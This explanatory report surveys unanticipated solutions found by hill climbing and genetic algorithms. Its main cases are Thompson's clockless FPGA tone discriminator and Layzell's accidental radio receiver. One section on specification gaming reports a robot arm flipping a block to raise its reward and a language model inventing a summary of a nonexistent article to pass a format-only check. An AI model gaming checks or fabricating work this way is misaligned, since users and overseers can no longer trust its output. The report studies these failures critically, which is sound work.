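# Unanticipated solutions found by hill climbing and other simple search methods

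## What is local search, and when is a solution unanticipated?

Local search solves a problem by repeatedly making a small change to a candidate solution and keeping the change if the result scores no worse than before. Programmers use it on problems too large to solve exactly, such as assigning many jobs to a few machines. Since the 1990s, local search and closely related methods have also produced circuits, programs and designs that the people running them did not foresee and in some cases could not explain afterwards. These results interest artificial intelligence researchers because a simple search has no intentions and no knowledge of its makers, so the surprise must come from what the search is allowed to change and how it scores the outcome.

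### Hill climbing

Before a search can start, somebody has to settle what it may produce and how to score it. The search space is the set of all candidates that the search could in principle produce. The fitness function is the rule that gives each candidate its score, and it is the only statement of the goal that the search receives. Anything the designers care about but leave out of the fitness function has no effect on which candidates survive. (Some fitness functions count merits and some count faults. With faults, a better score is a lower one.)

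The search often alters a string of symbols that encodes the candidate, called the genotype, rather than the candidate itself. For a circuit on a reprogrammable chip, the genotype might be a row of bits that sets the wiring, and the search scores the resulting circuit.

Hill climbing is the simplest local search, with one candidate at a time and no planning. Mitchell and Forrest, in *Fitness Landscapes*, describe a version for strings of 0s and 1s under the name random-mutation hill climbing. It runs as follows:

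1. Choose a string at random and score it.
2. Pick one position at random and flip the bit there.
3. Score the new string. If it does at least as well as the old one, keep it; otherwise go back to the old one.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the search reaches the best possible score or uses up its allowance of trials.

They also describe two stricter versions. Steepest-ascent hill climbing tries all single-bit flips and takes the one with the largest gain. Next-ascent hill climbing goes through the positions in order and takes any gain as soon as it appears. Neither accepts a tie. When no flip brings a gain, both record the current string and restart from a new random one.

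A candidate's neighbourhood is the set of candidates one allowed change away from it. Gasse (2026), in *Local Search on Vertex Coloring for Bipartite Graphs*, uses this idea to distinguish local search from global search, in which a single step can reach any candidate. Staying in the neighbourhood reduces the computation each step needs, but the search can end at a local optimum, a candidate that no single allowed change improves, though better ones may exist elsewhere. *Visualizing Multimodality in Combinatorial Search Landscapes* (2025) defines a fitness landscape as a search space X, a fitness function f and a neighbourhood rule N. Where lower scores are better, b is a local optimum if f(b) ≤ f(c) for every c in N(b). Since this definition depends on N, allowing a new kind of change can give b a better neighbour, so that it is no longer a local optimum.

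A local optimum can be very poor. Gasse studied the problem of colouring the points of a network with as few colours as possible so that no two linked points share a colour. All the networks in the study need only two colours, but Gasse proved that for any larger number, there is a network on which local search can get stuck at a colouring with at least that many. The usual remedies are to restart from new random candidates or to accept a worse candidate occasionally.

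### Genetic algorithms

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidates and makes new ones by mutating and recombining the better scorers. In the basic version that Mitchell and Forrest tested, the program scores every string in the population, then picks parents at random, with higher-scoring strings more likely to be picked. It cuts two parents at the same place and joins the front of one to the back of the other, which is called crossover. It also occasionally flips a bit in the offspring. The offspring form the next population, and the cycle repeats.

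Suppose the score is the number of 1s. The strings 11110000 and 00001111 score four each. Crossover can cut both in the middle and join the halves into 11111111 in one step, while a hill climber would need four successful flips. Crossover can therefore jump outside a hill climber's neighbourhood. A genetic algorithm may also keep a weaker candidate for a while, because selection only changes the odds. For these reasons it is not strictly a local search, but it looks ahead no further than a hill climber. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* that evolution lacks foresight and intention, and that a program needs only copying, variation and selection to reproduce it.

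One might expect the more elaborate method to win easily. Mitchell and Forrest had designed a test on which it should have. Their strings had 64 bits in eight blocks of eight. A block earned eight points if it was all 1s and nothing otherwise, so that crossover could assemble finished blocks from different parents. The genetic algorithm needed about 60,000 evaluations on average to find the perfect string. Steepest-ascent and next-ascent hill climbing never found it within 256,000. Random-mutation hill climbing took about 6,000. (The averages cover 200 runs, according to *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, an earlier account of the comparison.)

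The hill climbers performed differently because they handled ties differently. Most single flips complete no block and leave the score unchanged, so the strict climbers soon restarted, while the tolerant one kept moving among equal-scoring strings until it happened to complete a block. For N blocks of K bits, the tolerant climber's expected number of evaluations is about 2^K · N · (ln N + 0.577), or roughly 5,400 for eight blocks of eight, which is close to the measured figure. What Mitchell and Forrest call hitchhiking hindered the genetic algorithm. Once a string had a complete block, its copies spread through the population, along with any 0s in its other blocks.

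This is only one artificial landscape, which isn't enough to rank the two methods. Mitchell and Forrest also described an idealised genetic algorithm that would beat the hill climber by a factor of N, although the blocks to look for must be specified in advance. Still, a search that keeps a single candidate and changes it at random can do better than its simplicity suggests.

### Sorting three numbers

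Sorting three numbers is an example of hill climbing small enough to write out in full. The search starts from the list [3,1,2], and the score is the number of pairs in the wrong order, so lower is better and zero is perfect. The starting list scores 2 because the 3 comes before both the 1 and the 2. The table gives the score of every list that can be reached by one change, either swapping two adjacent items or deleting one item.

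| Change to [3,1,2] | Result | Pairs out of order |
|---|---|---|
| Swap 3 and 1 | [1,3,2] | 1 |
| Swap 1 and 2 | [3,2,1] | 3 |
| Delete 3 | [1,2] | 0 |
| Delete 1 | [3,2] | 1 |
| Delete 2 | [3,1] | 1 |

If the program may only swap, it goes to [1,3,2] and then to [1,2,3], which is in order. The same procedure sorts a list of any length. An unsorted list always contains two adjacent items in the wrong order, and swapping them lowers the count by one, so the search never gets stuck.

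If the program may also delete items, the best first move is to delete the 3, which leaves [1,2]. This list has a perfect score, so the search stops there with one item missing. The search usually loses items even if it doesn't always take the largest gain. A climber that tries changes at random and keeps any strict improvement will end with all three numbers only one time in twelve.

The fitness function is the same in both versions. When the program can only swap items, the search space contains the six orderings of three items, and only one scores zero. Allowing deletion enlarges the space to sixteen lists, including the empty one, and eight of them score zero. Having no pairs out of order is therefore enough to identify the full sorted list only when the program can't delete items.

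Scharnow, Tinnefeld and Wegener (2004), in *The Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms on Sorting and Shortest Paths Problems*, treated sorting as a search problem and defined the search space as the set of all orderings of the items, so no candidate could lose one. They compared five standard measures of how sorted a list is, using a hill climber that sometimes makes several changes at once, and the choice of measure still made a large difference. With four of the measures, including the number of pairs in the right order, the expected number of trials for n items grows no faster than n² log n. The fifth counts the unbroken ascending stretches in the list and gives the search very little guidance. They proved that the expected time with this measure grows exponentially for a version of the hill climber that moves items to new positions, assuming that a long stretch does not merge with another.

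Changing the score can create a trap for the three-number list. If the score is now the number of items in their correct positions, higher is better, and [3,2,1] scores one because only the 2 is in place. If the program can swap only adjacent items, either swap moves the 2 and lowers the score to zero. This makes [3,2,1] a local optimum, and a hill climber that reaches it stays there. If the program could swap any two items, [3,2,1] would no longer be a local optimum, because swapping the 3 and the 1 sorts the list.

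Something close to deletion has happened in practice. Lehman and colleagues describe GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolving changes to their code and scores each version by the number of tests it passes. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. Their tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed the tests because an empty list contains nothing out of order.

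### Unanticipated solutions

In this report, an unanticipated solution is a high-scoring candidate of a kind the designers had not thought of, whether or not they welcome it. A candidate can be anticipated without anyone having pictured it individually. Otherwise, almost every candidate in a large search space would be unanticipated, including an ordinary delivery route that nobody had written down. The person who wrote the sorting score, for example, had thought of all the orderings as a class, but not of shortened lists. The boundary is vague, and people will disagree about cases near it. The definition doesn't depend on how surprising a result is, or to whom.

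The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a narrower idea in *Unforeseen maximum*. A programmer looks over some options, finds that the best-scoring one is also a good one, and concludes that a system which maximises the score will do good. However, the system chooses from a larger set, which contains a higher-scoring option the programmer never considered. The shortened list does not quite fit, since [1,2] only ties with [1,2,3]. An unanticipated solution need not score higher than the intended one, as long as it scores well and the search reaches it first.

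People often use the same few anecdotes to illustrate different things, which are worth distinguishing. Sometimes a search yields a welcome design that nobody had thought of. The best-known example in AI is Move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. The move surprised human experts and proved pivotal in the game. AlphaGo is a far more elaborate system than a hill climber. Its move was welcome because the designers wanted a program that wins at Go, and the move helped it win.

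Specification gaming is scoring well by the stated measure without doing what the designers wanted. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe a simulated robot arm that was meant to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm learned to turn the red block upside down, which raised the bottom face without stacking the block. The empty list from GenProg is another example.

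Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, define specification gaming as an action that scores highly but that the model's developers or users did not intend. "Did not intend" has to mean "did not want", because Move 37 would qualify if it meant only "did not plan". Their experiments show that specification gaming can be anticipated. They built eight settings, each with a loophole, and every leading language model they tested exploited the loophole at least some of the time in most settings. In one setting, the model had to complete a set of tasks, but the file describing one task was empty and the automatic check tested only the answer's format. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 made up a summary of an article that did not exist. The experimenters had foreseen such answers, although they would not want them from a working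 assistant.

No feature of the score separates gaming from a welcome discovery. Krakovna and colleagues place the two on a spectrum and say that there is no objective way to tell them apart. The same behavior can be a success or a failure depending on the purpose of the work. In their example, the arm's upturned block is a success for somebody who only wants to know whether a learning algorithm can raise a given score, but a failure for somebody who wants stacked blocks.

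Some designs work even though nobody understands how. Whether people understand a design is separate from whether it does what its designers wanted. The GenProg solution was unforeseen and unwanted, but it is easy to see how an empty list passes a test for order.

A single solution can fit several of these descriptions. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, cite a search for an oscillator that produced a makeshift radio, which picked up signals from nearby computers. This was a case of gaming, because the search was meant to produce an oscillator, but it was also a design nobody had thought of. Another circuit, produced by a genetic algorithm in the 1990s, told two tones apart as its maker had intended, but years later its analysts still could not say exactly how it measured time.

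## How did an evolved chip tell two tones apart without a clock?

Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex evolved the tone circuit in the mid-1990s on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose memory bits set its logic cells and the wiring between them. A genetic algorithm generated candidate settings, and a desktop computer loaded each one onto the chip and measured what it did. Researchers call this intrinsic evolution, as opposed to testing candidates in a simulation and putting only the finished design on a chip. Thompson explains in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996) that he wanted the search to be able to use anything the silicon physically does, including effects that an idealised simulation would leave out.

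### The chip and the task

The chip was a test version of the Xilinx XC6216, which has 4,096 cells in a 64 by 64 grid. Thompson's search configured a 10 by 10 corner of it. Each cell computes a logical function, such as AND or OR, of signals from its four neighbours. On each side, the cell can send out either the result or a signal that came in on another side, so it can pass one neighbour's signal along while computing something else. Eighteen bits configure each cell, so the genotype for the whole corner is a string of 1,800 bits. Thompson could load random strings without checking them first, because the chip's internal wires carry signals in only one direction and two outputs can never be connected to each other, so no string can damage the chip.

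The input was a square wave, a voltage that switches abruptly between high and low, at either 1 or 10 kilohertz. Thompson wanted the output to stay at 5 volts for one tone and at 0 volts for the other. This is easy with a clock, because a circuit can count ticks between switches of the input, but Thompson supplied no clock or external timing components. Each cell on the chip responds in less than 5 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), while the input stays high for 50 microseconds at 10 kilohertz and 500 microseconds at 1 kilohertz. Even a signal that passed through all 100 cells in turn would come out within half a microsecond, a hundredth of the time the 10-kilohertz input stays high. Many people who were told of the task thought it was impossible.

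The genetic algorithm started from 50 random strings. In each generation it copied the best string unchanged into the next and filled the other 49 places with offspring. It picked parents by rank, so that the best string had on average twice as many offspring as the middle one. The probability of crossover was 0.7, and mutation flipped an average of 2.7 bits per string. Each test took five seconds, so 5,000 generations of 50 tests come to about two weeks of testing. The whole experiment took two to three weeks, during which Thompson worked on something else.

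### How the score worked

In each test, the circuit received five half-second bursts of each tone, in an order that changed every time. An integrator, a device that adds up a voltage over time, took a reading of the output for each burst. If iₜ is the reading for burst t, the fitness function is, apart from a constant factor:

F = | k₁ · (sum of iₜ over the 1 kHz bursts) − k₂ · (sum of iₜ over the 10 kHz bursts) |

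A circuit scores well if its average output voltage during one tone is very different from its average during the other. The vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference counts, so it doesn't matter which tone gives the higher voltage. The constant factor doesn't affect selection, because the algorithm selected parents by rank.

The two calibration constants, k₁ = 1/30,730.746 and k₂ = 1/30,527.973, correct for the integrator, which gave slightly different readings for the two frequencies. Judging by the constants, the difference was about 0.7 percent. A circuit that only connects the input to the output should score zero, because its output is high half the time whichever tone is playing. With both constants set to 1, however, it earned a small positive score, which made it a local optimum from which the search never escaped. Thompson measured the discrepancy and set the constants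 to cancel it.

In earlier experiments, which failed, Thompson had scored circuits only on whether the output was above or below the voltage that separates a logical 1 from a logical 0. His explanation is that this kind of search needs a path of very small improvements, each of which must raise the score. If a mutation slightly lowers the output during one tone without crossing the threshold, the average voltages for the two tones differ a little more and the circuit moves up the ranking, but a threshold score would not change. Counting ascending stretches was a poor guide to sorting for much the same reason.

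### From copying the input to separating the tones

Thompson kept an oscilloscope connected to the output and photographed the behaviour of the best circuit at intervals.

| Generation | Output during the 1 kHz tone | Output during the 10 kHz tone |
|---|---|---|
| First | Steady 5 V | Steady 5 V |
| 220 | Roughly a copy of the input | Roughly a copy of the input |
| 650 | High, with occasional low pulses | Roughly a copy of the input |
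| 1,100 | Almost perfectly steady 5 V | Roughly a copy of the input |
| 1,400 | Mostly high, with irregular waves | Mostly low, with irregular waves |
| 2,800 | Low | High, with rapid glitches |
| 3,500 | Steady 0 V, apart from rare spikes | Steady 5 V, apart from rare spikes |
| 4,100 | Steady 0 V | Steady 5 V |

No circuit in the first generation could do the task at all, and the best one ranked first only because of measurement noise. By generation 1,100, the output stayed near 5 volts for the 1 kilohertz tone but still copied the 10 kilohertz tone. A copied square wave averages 2.5 volts, so the two averages were about 2.5 volts apart out of a possible 5, and any large gain had to come from the response to the 10 kilohertz tone. By generation 1,400, the steady response to the 1 kilohertz tone had given way to a much messier one, but the output was now mostly high for that tone and mostly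 low for the other. This scored better because the fitness function compared only the average voltages.

Some of the signals during evolution were not digital. As early as generation 220, the high part of the output carried a ripple faster than the chip's logic can switch. By generation 2,550 the waveforms would, in Thompson's words, "seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". A logic gate is a small group of transistors with very high amplification. Designers follow rules that keep the transistors fully on or fully off almost all the time, so that they can think in 0s and 1s and ignore the voltages in between. They also divide a circuit into parts and restrict how the parts affect one another, because nobody can work with equations for every piece of metal and silicon at once. The search had none of these rules and kept a configuration if its measured output was better, whatever the transistors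 were doing.

At some point between generations 1,400 and 2,800 the output also inverted, so that the 10 kilohertz tone now gave the high voltage. Thompson had used the absolute value in scoring the circuits so that either arrangement would count. He advises letting a search solve a problem in as many ways as possible, since solutions are easier to find when there are more of them.

The last visible spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. Thompson let the algorithm run for roughly another thousand generations, saw no further change, and took the best string of generation 5,000 as the final circuit.

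Although the algorithm kept 50 strings, they had become genetically similar before the score began to rise. Crossover between near-identical parents produces little new, so most of the progress probably came from small mutations to one kind of circuit, which is close to what a hill climber does.

### Finding the cells that mattered

Thompson first looked for parts of the final circuit that could not affect the output. He traced every path through wires and cells to the output, including paths through inputs that a cell's logical function should have ignored, because he did not know how these cells behaved in unclocked loops. About half of the cells had no path to the output.

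Thompson then tested the cells by clamping them, which means fixing a cell's computed result at a constant 0 or 1. A program picked a cell at random, clamped it to a random value and ran a longer fitness test than the ones used during evolution. If performance dropped, the program released the cell. Otherwise it left the clamp in place and tried another cell. This procedure is itself a hill climb. In the top-left corner, clamping any single cell did too little harm for the test to detect, but the circuit was noticeably worse once the program had clamped them all. Thompson settled those cases by hand, watching the oscilloscope for several minutes after each clamp for occasional spikes.

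Only 32 cells had to stay unclamped. The first test had eliminated some of these, which Thompson shaded grey on his diagram. No path connected the grey cells to the output, yet clamping them made the circuit worse. Clamping those in the top-left corner caused only a few unwanted pulses or a short delay when the tone changed. One at the bottom right mattered far more. Two working connections passed through it, but what severely degraded the circuit was clamping the result of the cell's own function, which none of its neighbours used.

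Thompson suggested that the grey cells might affect their neighbours through the shared power supply or through electromagnetic coupling, in which a changing signal in one wire disturbs a nearby wire. In *Evolving A Conscious Machine*, a magazine article based partly on interviews with Thompson, Taubes (1998) adds the silicon underneath the circuit as a third possibility and calls electromagnetic coupling the most likely.

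Thompson also told Taubes that a human designer would have needed 10 to 100 times as many logic elements, or else a clock. This is an expert's estimate, and neither account compares the evolved circuit with a hand-made one. In his paper, Thompson claimed only that the circuit used significantly less silicon than a human design would, and he conceded that a genius designer might prove him wrong.

### What the circuit does during a pulse

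In 1999 Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell tried to work out how the circuit operates. They began by treating the cells as ordinary logic gates and drawing a logic diagram, which they divided into parts A, B and C. The diagram contains several loops, in which a gate's output feeds back to its own input. Nothing controlled when these loops acted, whereas digital designers let loops act only at set moments, usually the ticks of a clock, so that the gates have time to settle in between.

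Many of the gates, however, are types such as AND and OR, where one input can decide the output alone. For example, if one input of an AND gate is 0, its output is 0 whatever the other input is. When the circuit's input goes high, a cascade of such gates breaks every loop in parts A and B. Within 20 nanoseconds, all the gates in those two parts reach fixed values, which they keep until the input falls. Part C, which supplies the circuit's output, feeds that output back to itself while the input is high and so holds the value it already had.

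The output therefore changes only when the input falls. Thompson and Layzell next tried single pulses instead of continuous tones. The search had never tested any circuit on single pulses, but this one responded correctly. A 50-microsecond pulse switched the output to high, and more short pulses left it there. A single 500-microsecond pulse switched it back to low. (The online text of their analysis gives these widths in milliseconds, but half a cycle lasts 50 microseconds at 10 kilohertz and 500 microseconds at 1 kilohertz.) The output reached the right level within 200 nanoseconds of the end of the pulse. The time the input stayed low between pulses made no difference, even when it was only 200 nanoseconds.

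The chip's behavior is very hard to explain from its logic diagram. For more than 99.9 percent of even the shorter pulse, none of the gates in the diagram change. They hold the same values after 50 microseconds as after 500, so their values don't show how much time has passed. Yet almost as soon as the pulse ends, the output depends on how long it lasted.

Thompson and Layzell looked in several ways for activity they might have missed. The chip's power consumption fell to its idle level during a pulse. They also routed internal signals to the outside pins, one at a time. The extra wiring sometimes upset the circuit, but they observed at least one signal from every loop while the circuit was still working, and none showed activity during the pulse. Since a very short signal might circulate without reaching a pin, they also built a detector for such signals out of two of the chip's own cells,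 but it detected none.

They then simulated the circuit with a wide range of time delays and stray capacitances. The simulated circuit never distinguished the two pulse lengths, although the simulation confirmed that the gates settle within a few tens of nanoseconds. Finally, they built the circuit out of separate small chips, imitating the way the FPGA makes its gates and matching the relative delays. That version failed too, so whatever measured the time in the FPGA was missing from both the simulation and the rebuilt circuit.

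The best clue came from the history of the run. Thompson and Layzell went back to the first circuit that had responded to frequency. After each pulse, its output oscillated at one of two rates, depending on the pulse's length. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the slower rate. The two circuits have the same logic diagram, because the mutations between them altered only such things as which neighbour supplied an input that the cell's function did not use. On the real chip, these changes were the first step towards separating the tones, although a simulation of the logic would have shown no effect and a designer working from the diagram would have had no reason to make them.

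The final circuit seems to work in a similar way. When the input falls, the loops in part A become active again and start to oscillate, and the first 100 nanoseconds or so of this oscillation depend on how long the pulse was. Parts B and C convert the brief difference into a steady output. Thompson and Layzell reproduced this second stage in simulation. It depends on precise time delays in the connections from part A to the other two parts, and all the grey cells lie on or right beside those connections. Varying the delays in the simulation had an effect similar to interfering with the grey cells on the chip. So the grey cells only fine-tune a few sensitive delays.

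They did not find out how the length of the pulse affects part A. They ruled out signals circulating in the loops, warming of the chip by its own activity, and metastability, in which a gate hovers between 0 and 1. They guessed that a stray capacitance somewhere on the chip slowly charges or discharges during the pulse, but could not confirm it. The analysis did let them conclude that the circuit was very unlikely to run well for a long time and then suddenly misbehave, because every high half-cycle returns the gates in parts A and B to the same fixed state.

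Thompson expected strange circuits, since he had removed the usual design rules to get them. This one can still fairly be called unanticipated, because he had not thought of a circuit that responds to the length of a pulse while its gates are inactive. The circuit separates the tones as he wanted, so it isn't a case of specification gaming. He didn't want a circuit fitted so closely to one chip in one laboratory, but the score included no penalty for that.

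### What popular accounts get wrong

Some widely repeated details of this story are wrong. According to Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* (2007), the circuit used 37 of its 100 gates, five of them had no connection to the rest, and disabling any one of the five destroyed its ability to separate the tones. Thompson puts the number of working cells at 32, and Taubes reports that the other 68 could be held constant without harm. Both include the grey cells in the 32. Someone may have counted the grey cells twice, since 32 plus five is 37, but this is only a guess. The claim that disabling any one of these cells destroyed the circuit's ability is true at most for the one at the bottom right, since those in the top-left corner had only a small effect.

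The 1999 analysis showed that the disconnected cells change the delays in nearby connections, but it did not establish the physical mechanism. Electromagnetic coupling may well be the cause. Thompson suggested it as a possibility before he knew what the cells did, but it is often repeated as fact, including by Lehman and colleagues.

The most important error is the idea that the tone circuit worked nowhere else, when measurements showed a milder problem. Taubes writes that Thompson's circuits failed if the temperature changed by a few degrees or if he loaded them onto another chip of the same type, but he is describing several evolved circuits. One of them stopped working at a public demonstration when Thompson changed the program on the attached computer.

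Thompson loaded the whole final population onto a different 10 by 10 region of the same chip. The string that had been best scored about 7 percent lower there, but another came within 0.1 percent of a perfect score, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. When he moved the new population back to the original region, the string that had been best in the new region lost some of its score, but another worked perfectly. So a single copied string was less reliable than the population it came from. A string that lost 7 percent still mostly worked, though the loss would matter in a component that must never give a wrong output.

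This was still the same chip. Thompson and Layzell later reported that performance also fell on a second, nominally identical chip, though they did not say by how much. Damn Interesting's claim that the circuit did not work reliably on other chips is roughly accurate.

The temperature of the chip's case had stayed within 5 degrees of 31.2 °C during the run, and the circuit worked perfectly over that whole range. Thompson then heated the chip to 43.0 °C with a 60-watt light bulb, and separately cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening all the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. In both cases the circuit made mistakes on one of the tones a small fraction of the time. Lehman and colleagues write that the circuit worked only at the specific temperature of the laboratory, which is right only if "worked" means "worked perfectly".

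The errors were small because both test tones lay well outside the band of frequencies where the circuit's output flickered. At 31.2 °C the output was steadily high for any frequency above 4.5 kilohertz and steadily low for any below 1.6 kilohertz. In between it flickered, spending more time high as the frequency rose. This band moved up as the circuit warmed and down as it cooled, and mistakes began only when one edge reached a test tone. Some drift was to be expected, because the circuit's only time reference was the behaviour of its own components, which changes with temperature.

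### Attempts to repeat the experiment

*Evolution in Materio* describes an early variation in a different medium. The search applied signals to a physical material to evolve a device that could separate tones of 100 hertz and 5 kilohertz. Some attempts failed, but at least one succeeded. The score was the percentage of output samples on the correct side of a threshold. This kind of scoring had failed for Thompson, but it can work in other conditions.

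Repeating the work on FPGAs was harder. In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) blame the loss of the Xilinx XC6200 series. Xilinx had published what each configuration bit did, but it discontinued the series soon after Thompson's experiments, and manufacturers kept the formats of later chips secret. Research of this kind largely stopped, then became possible again when engineers worked out and published the format of a cheap modern chip, the Lattice iCE40.

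Whitley and colleagues used 96 cells of an iCE40, again without a clock. To check that the method worked, they first evolved a circuit to make its output voltage swing as widely as possible. They then evolved an oscillator, which matched its target frequency after about 75 generations, though the frequency drifted by as much as 100 hertz. They were still working on the tone discriminator when they published. One obstacle was that each candidate took 3.5 seconds to load, so loading alone would take about ten days in a run with as many tests as Thompson's.

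*Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reports a repeat of Thompson's experiment, in which a tone discriminator evolved on the same family of chips. Thompson's success was therefore not peculiar to the XC6216. The new set-up could reconfigure the chip more than 130 times as often as earlier ones.

Researchers have since evolved unclocked circuits for harder tasks. In *Using evolutionary computation to optimize task performance of unclocked, recurrent Boolean circuits*, Norman-Tenazas, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024) evolved the gate functions in unclocked FPGA networks that classify images. Accuracy improved by about 30 percent, and the circuits processed more than three million samples per second.

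Whitley and colleagues found an even stronger dependence on a single chip. They loaded their evolved oscillator onto three other chips of the same model. Two gave no measurable output, and the third oscillated at a different frequency, about 30 kilohertz. Heating the original chip to 62 °C raised the frequency greatly until the output dropped to zero, and normal behaviour returned once the chip had cooled. Differences between the chips are part of the cause. When the team loaded a simple hand-designed oscillator onto four of them, its frequency ranged from 9.365 to 9.912 megahertz, a spread of nearly 6 percent. That circuit still ran on all four chips, while the evolved one ran properly only on the single chip used to test it during the search.

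## Why did a search for an oscillator build a radio receiver?

The tone discriminator was hard to analyse partly because nobody can probe the inside of an FPGA. Layzell had already built a more accessible test board to avoid this problem. He used it to evolve oscillators, circuits whose output voltage rises and falls at a regular rate without any input. The experiment also produced the makeshift radio that Soares and Fallenstein cite.

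### The evolvable motherboard

*The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’* (Layzell, 1998) describes a triangular grid of 48 by 48 wires joined by about 1,500 electronic switches. Up to six plug-in boards hold the components, such as transistors, and each board connects to eight of the wires. A computer can connect the components in any combination by setting the switches, which takes less than a millisecond. Layzell put the number of possible circuits at 10^420. An experimenter can measure the voltage at any point on the grid, or swap a component to see whether the circuit still works.

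Many random circuits connect the power supply straight to 0 volts, which could burn out a switch. Each switch can carry about 25 milliamps and has a resistance of at least 50 ohms when closed. Any short circuit passes through at least two switches, so its resistance is at least 100 ohms, and a 2.5-volt supply can drive no more than 25 milliamps through it.

Because of this resistance, the switches could act as resistors as well as route signals. In one early experiment, Layzell gave the search a poor hand-made NOT gate, a circuit whose output is the opposite of its input. The gate's score tripled in 470 generations, mainly because the search connected the transistor to 0 volts through every spare path at once. Parallel paths have a lower combined resistance than one path alone, and this gate works better when that resistance is low.

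### Why noise earned a reward

Conventional oscillators get their timing from a capacitor that discharges through a resistor. Low frequencies usually need large capacitors, which are hard to build into a chip. Layzell wanted to evolve a 25-kilohertz oscillator from ten bipolar transistors, a common amplifying component, with no capacitors. An earlier search had produced a circuit, the tone discriminator, that got its timing from stray electrical properties of the hardware.

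A loop of logic gates is likely to oscillate, but a network of transistors does so only if the voltages and currents inside it are within narrow limits. Random transistor circuits almost never meet these conditions, as Layzell confirmed in preliminary experiments that rewarded only oscillation. He then rewarded the amplitude of the output, even when it was only noise. A circuit that amplifies noise is not an oscillator, but an oscillator needs an amplifier, so the search could begin by finding one.

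Bird and Layzell (2002), in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, give the fitness function. The computer loaded each circuit, waited 5 milliseconds for the measuring equipment to settle, and took 20 samples over the next 2 milliseconds. If a is the average amplitude, f the average frequency, and f_min and f_max the lowest and highest frequencies in the sample, the score is:

F = a + k · (f_min / f_max) · (f_target − |f_target − f|) when f is above 60 Hz

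F = a when f is 60 Hz or below

The last bracket is largest when the frequency equals the target. The ratio f_min/f_max is 1 for a steady frequency and falls as the frequency varies more. The constant k converts frequency to voltage, and k · f_target is 3 volts, so a steady signal at 25 kilohertz scores 3 points plus its amplitude. The table gives the scores for four invented outputs, with amplitude also in volts.

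| Output | Amplitude | Average frequency | f_min/f_max | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady oscillation on target | 0.10 V | 25 kHz | 1 | 3.10 |
| Amplified stray signal | 0.03 V | 24.5 kHz | 0.96 | 2.85 |
| Steady oscillation, too slow | 1.00 V | 10 kHz | 1 | 2.20 |
| Amplified noise | 0.05 V | 25 kHz | 0.11 | 0.38 |

The stray signal earns 2.82 of the 3 points available for frequency. It outscores a real oscillator whose amplitude is over 30 times larger, because the formula doesn't depend on the signal's source.

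Bird and Layzell attribute the radio to the reward for amplifying noise. Judging by these figures, that reward mattered mainly at the start, since amplitude contributes only 0.03 to the stray signal's score. The frequency meter did not register signals weaker than 10 millivolts. Rewarding amplitude favoured better amplifiers, and once an amplifier had raised a stray signal above that level, it could receive the much larger reward for frequency.

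Layzell had foreseen one kind of stray signal. Mains electricity in Britain alternates at 50 hertz, so he set the 60-hertz minimum to keep circuits from earning the frequency reward by picking up mains hum. The minimum did not exclude stray signals at higher frequencies.

### An aerial made from an open switch

Ten of the 20 runs produced the oscillators Layzell wanted, with frequencies within 1 percent of 25 kilohertz and amplitudes of at least 100 millivolts. They were the first oscillators evolved on real hardware to reach their target frequency.

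Other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that their output was only 10 to 50 millivolts and that its frequency fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell inferred that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from nearby PCs, and that the signals were steady enough over 2 milliseconds to earn a good score.

A radio receiver needs an aerial and an input with very high impedance, or opposition to current. The copper tracks printed on the motherboard served as the aerial. An aerial this small supplies so little current that an ordinary input would drain the signal away. The tracks led to an open switch, which a designer would treat as a gap in the circuit, but its impedance is finite, at least 100 megohms.

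The experimenters confirmed the high impedance by bringing a hand close to the circuits. In many of the circuits that did not oscillate, the output voltage rose and stayed high while the person remained there, then fell if the person touched earth. An electrometer, an instrument that detects electric charge while drawing almost no current, behaves the same way. This test doesn't identify the source of the signals, and neither of the two accounts Bird and Layzell co-wrote mentions switching off the PCs to check whether the signals came from them.

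The other account, *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots* by Bird, Layzell and colleagues, appeared in the art and science journal *Leonardo* in 2003. A late editorial change made it sound as though the researchers had arranged the high-impedance input themselves. The journal later printed a correction saying that the circuits had achieved this. Layzell told Salon, in *When machines breed* (2004), that he had reacted to the radio with "a mixture of respect and humor".

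The successful oscillators were difficult to explain too. Thompson had earlier evolved a slow oscillator in simulation that combined two fast, closely matched oscillations, but probing a typical circuit on the motherboard ruled out this method. Swapping the circuit's transistors for nominally identical ones changed its frequency by as much as 30 percent. The circuit did not oscillate in a simulation that included all the stray capacitance Layzell expected. The switches probably played a part, but although he could probe the transistors directly, the switches were sealed inside chips and he could measure them only at their terminals.

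### The oscilloscope and the soldering iron

In another of his early experiments, Layzell evolved a NOT gate without starting from a hand-made circuit. The search could use two transistors and had about 10^77 possible circuits. For about 2,000 generations it found nothing that consistently scored better than a constant output, and then it reached a nearly perfect score within about 50 more.

The winning gate did not use the 0-volt line and, in theory, should not have worked. Its current was reaching 0 volts through the 10-megohm input resistance of the oscilloscope that Layzell was using to watch the output. When he unplugged the oscilloscope, the gate stopped working. It worked almost as well with other transistors, so it did not depend on the quirks of particular components. A later NOT gate, which used eight of the ten transistors then available, did not need the oscilloscope.

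Some of the evolved oscillators stopped working when somebody unplugged a soldering iron at a nearby workbench. Unplugging it had apparently caused a tiny jump in the supply voltage, despite extensive filtering, and this was enough to stop the oscillation. The circuits didn't need the iron, since after reloading they worked whether it was on or off.

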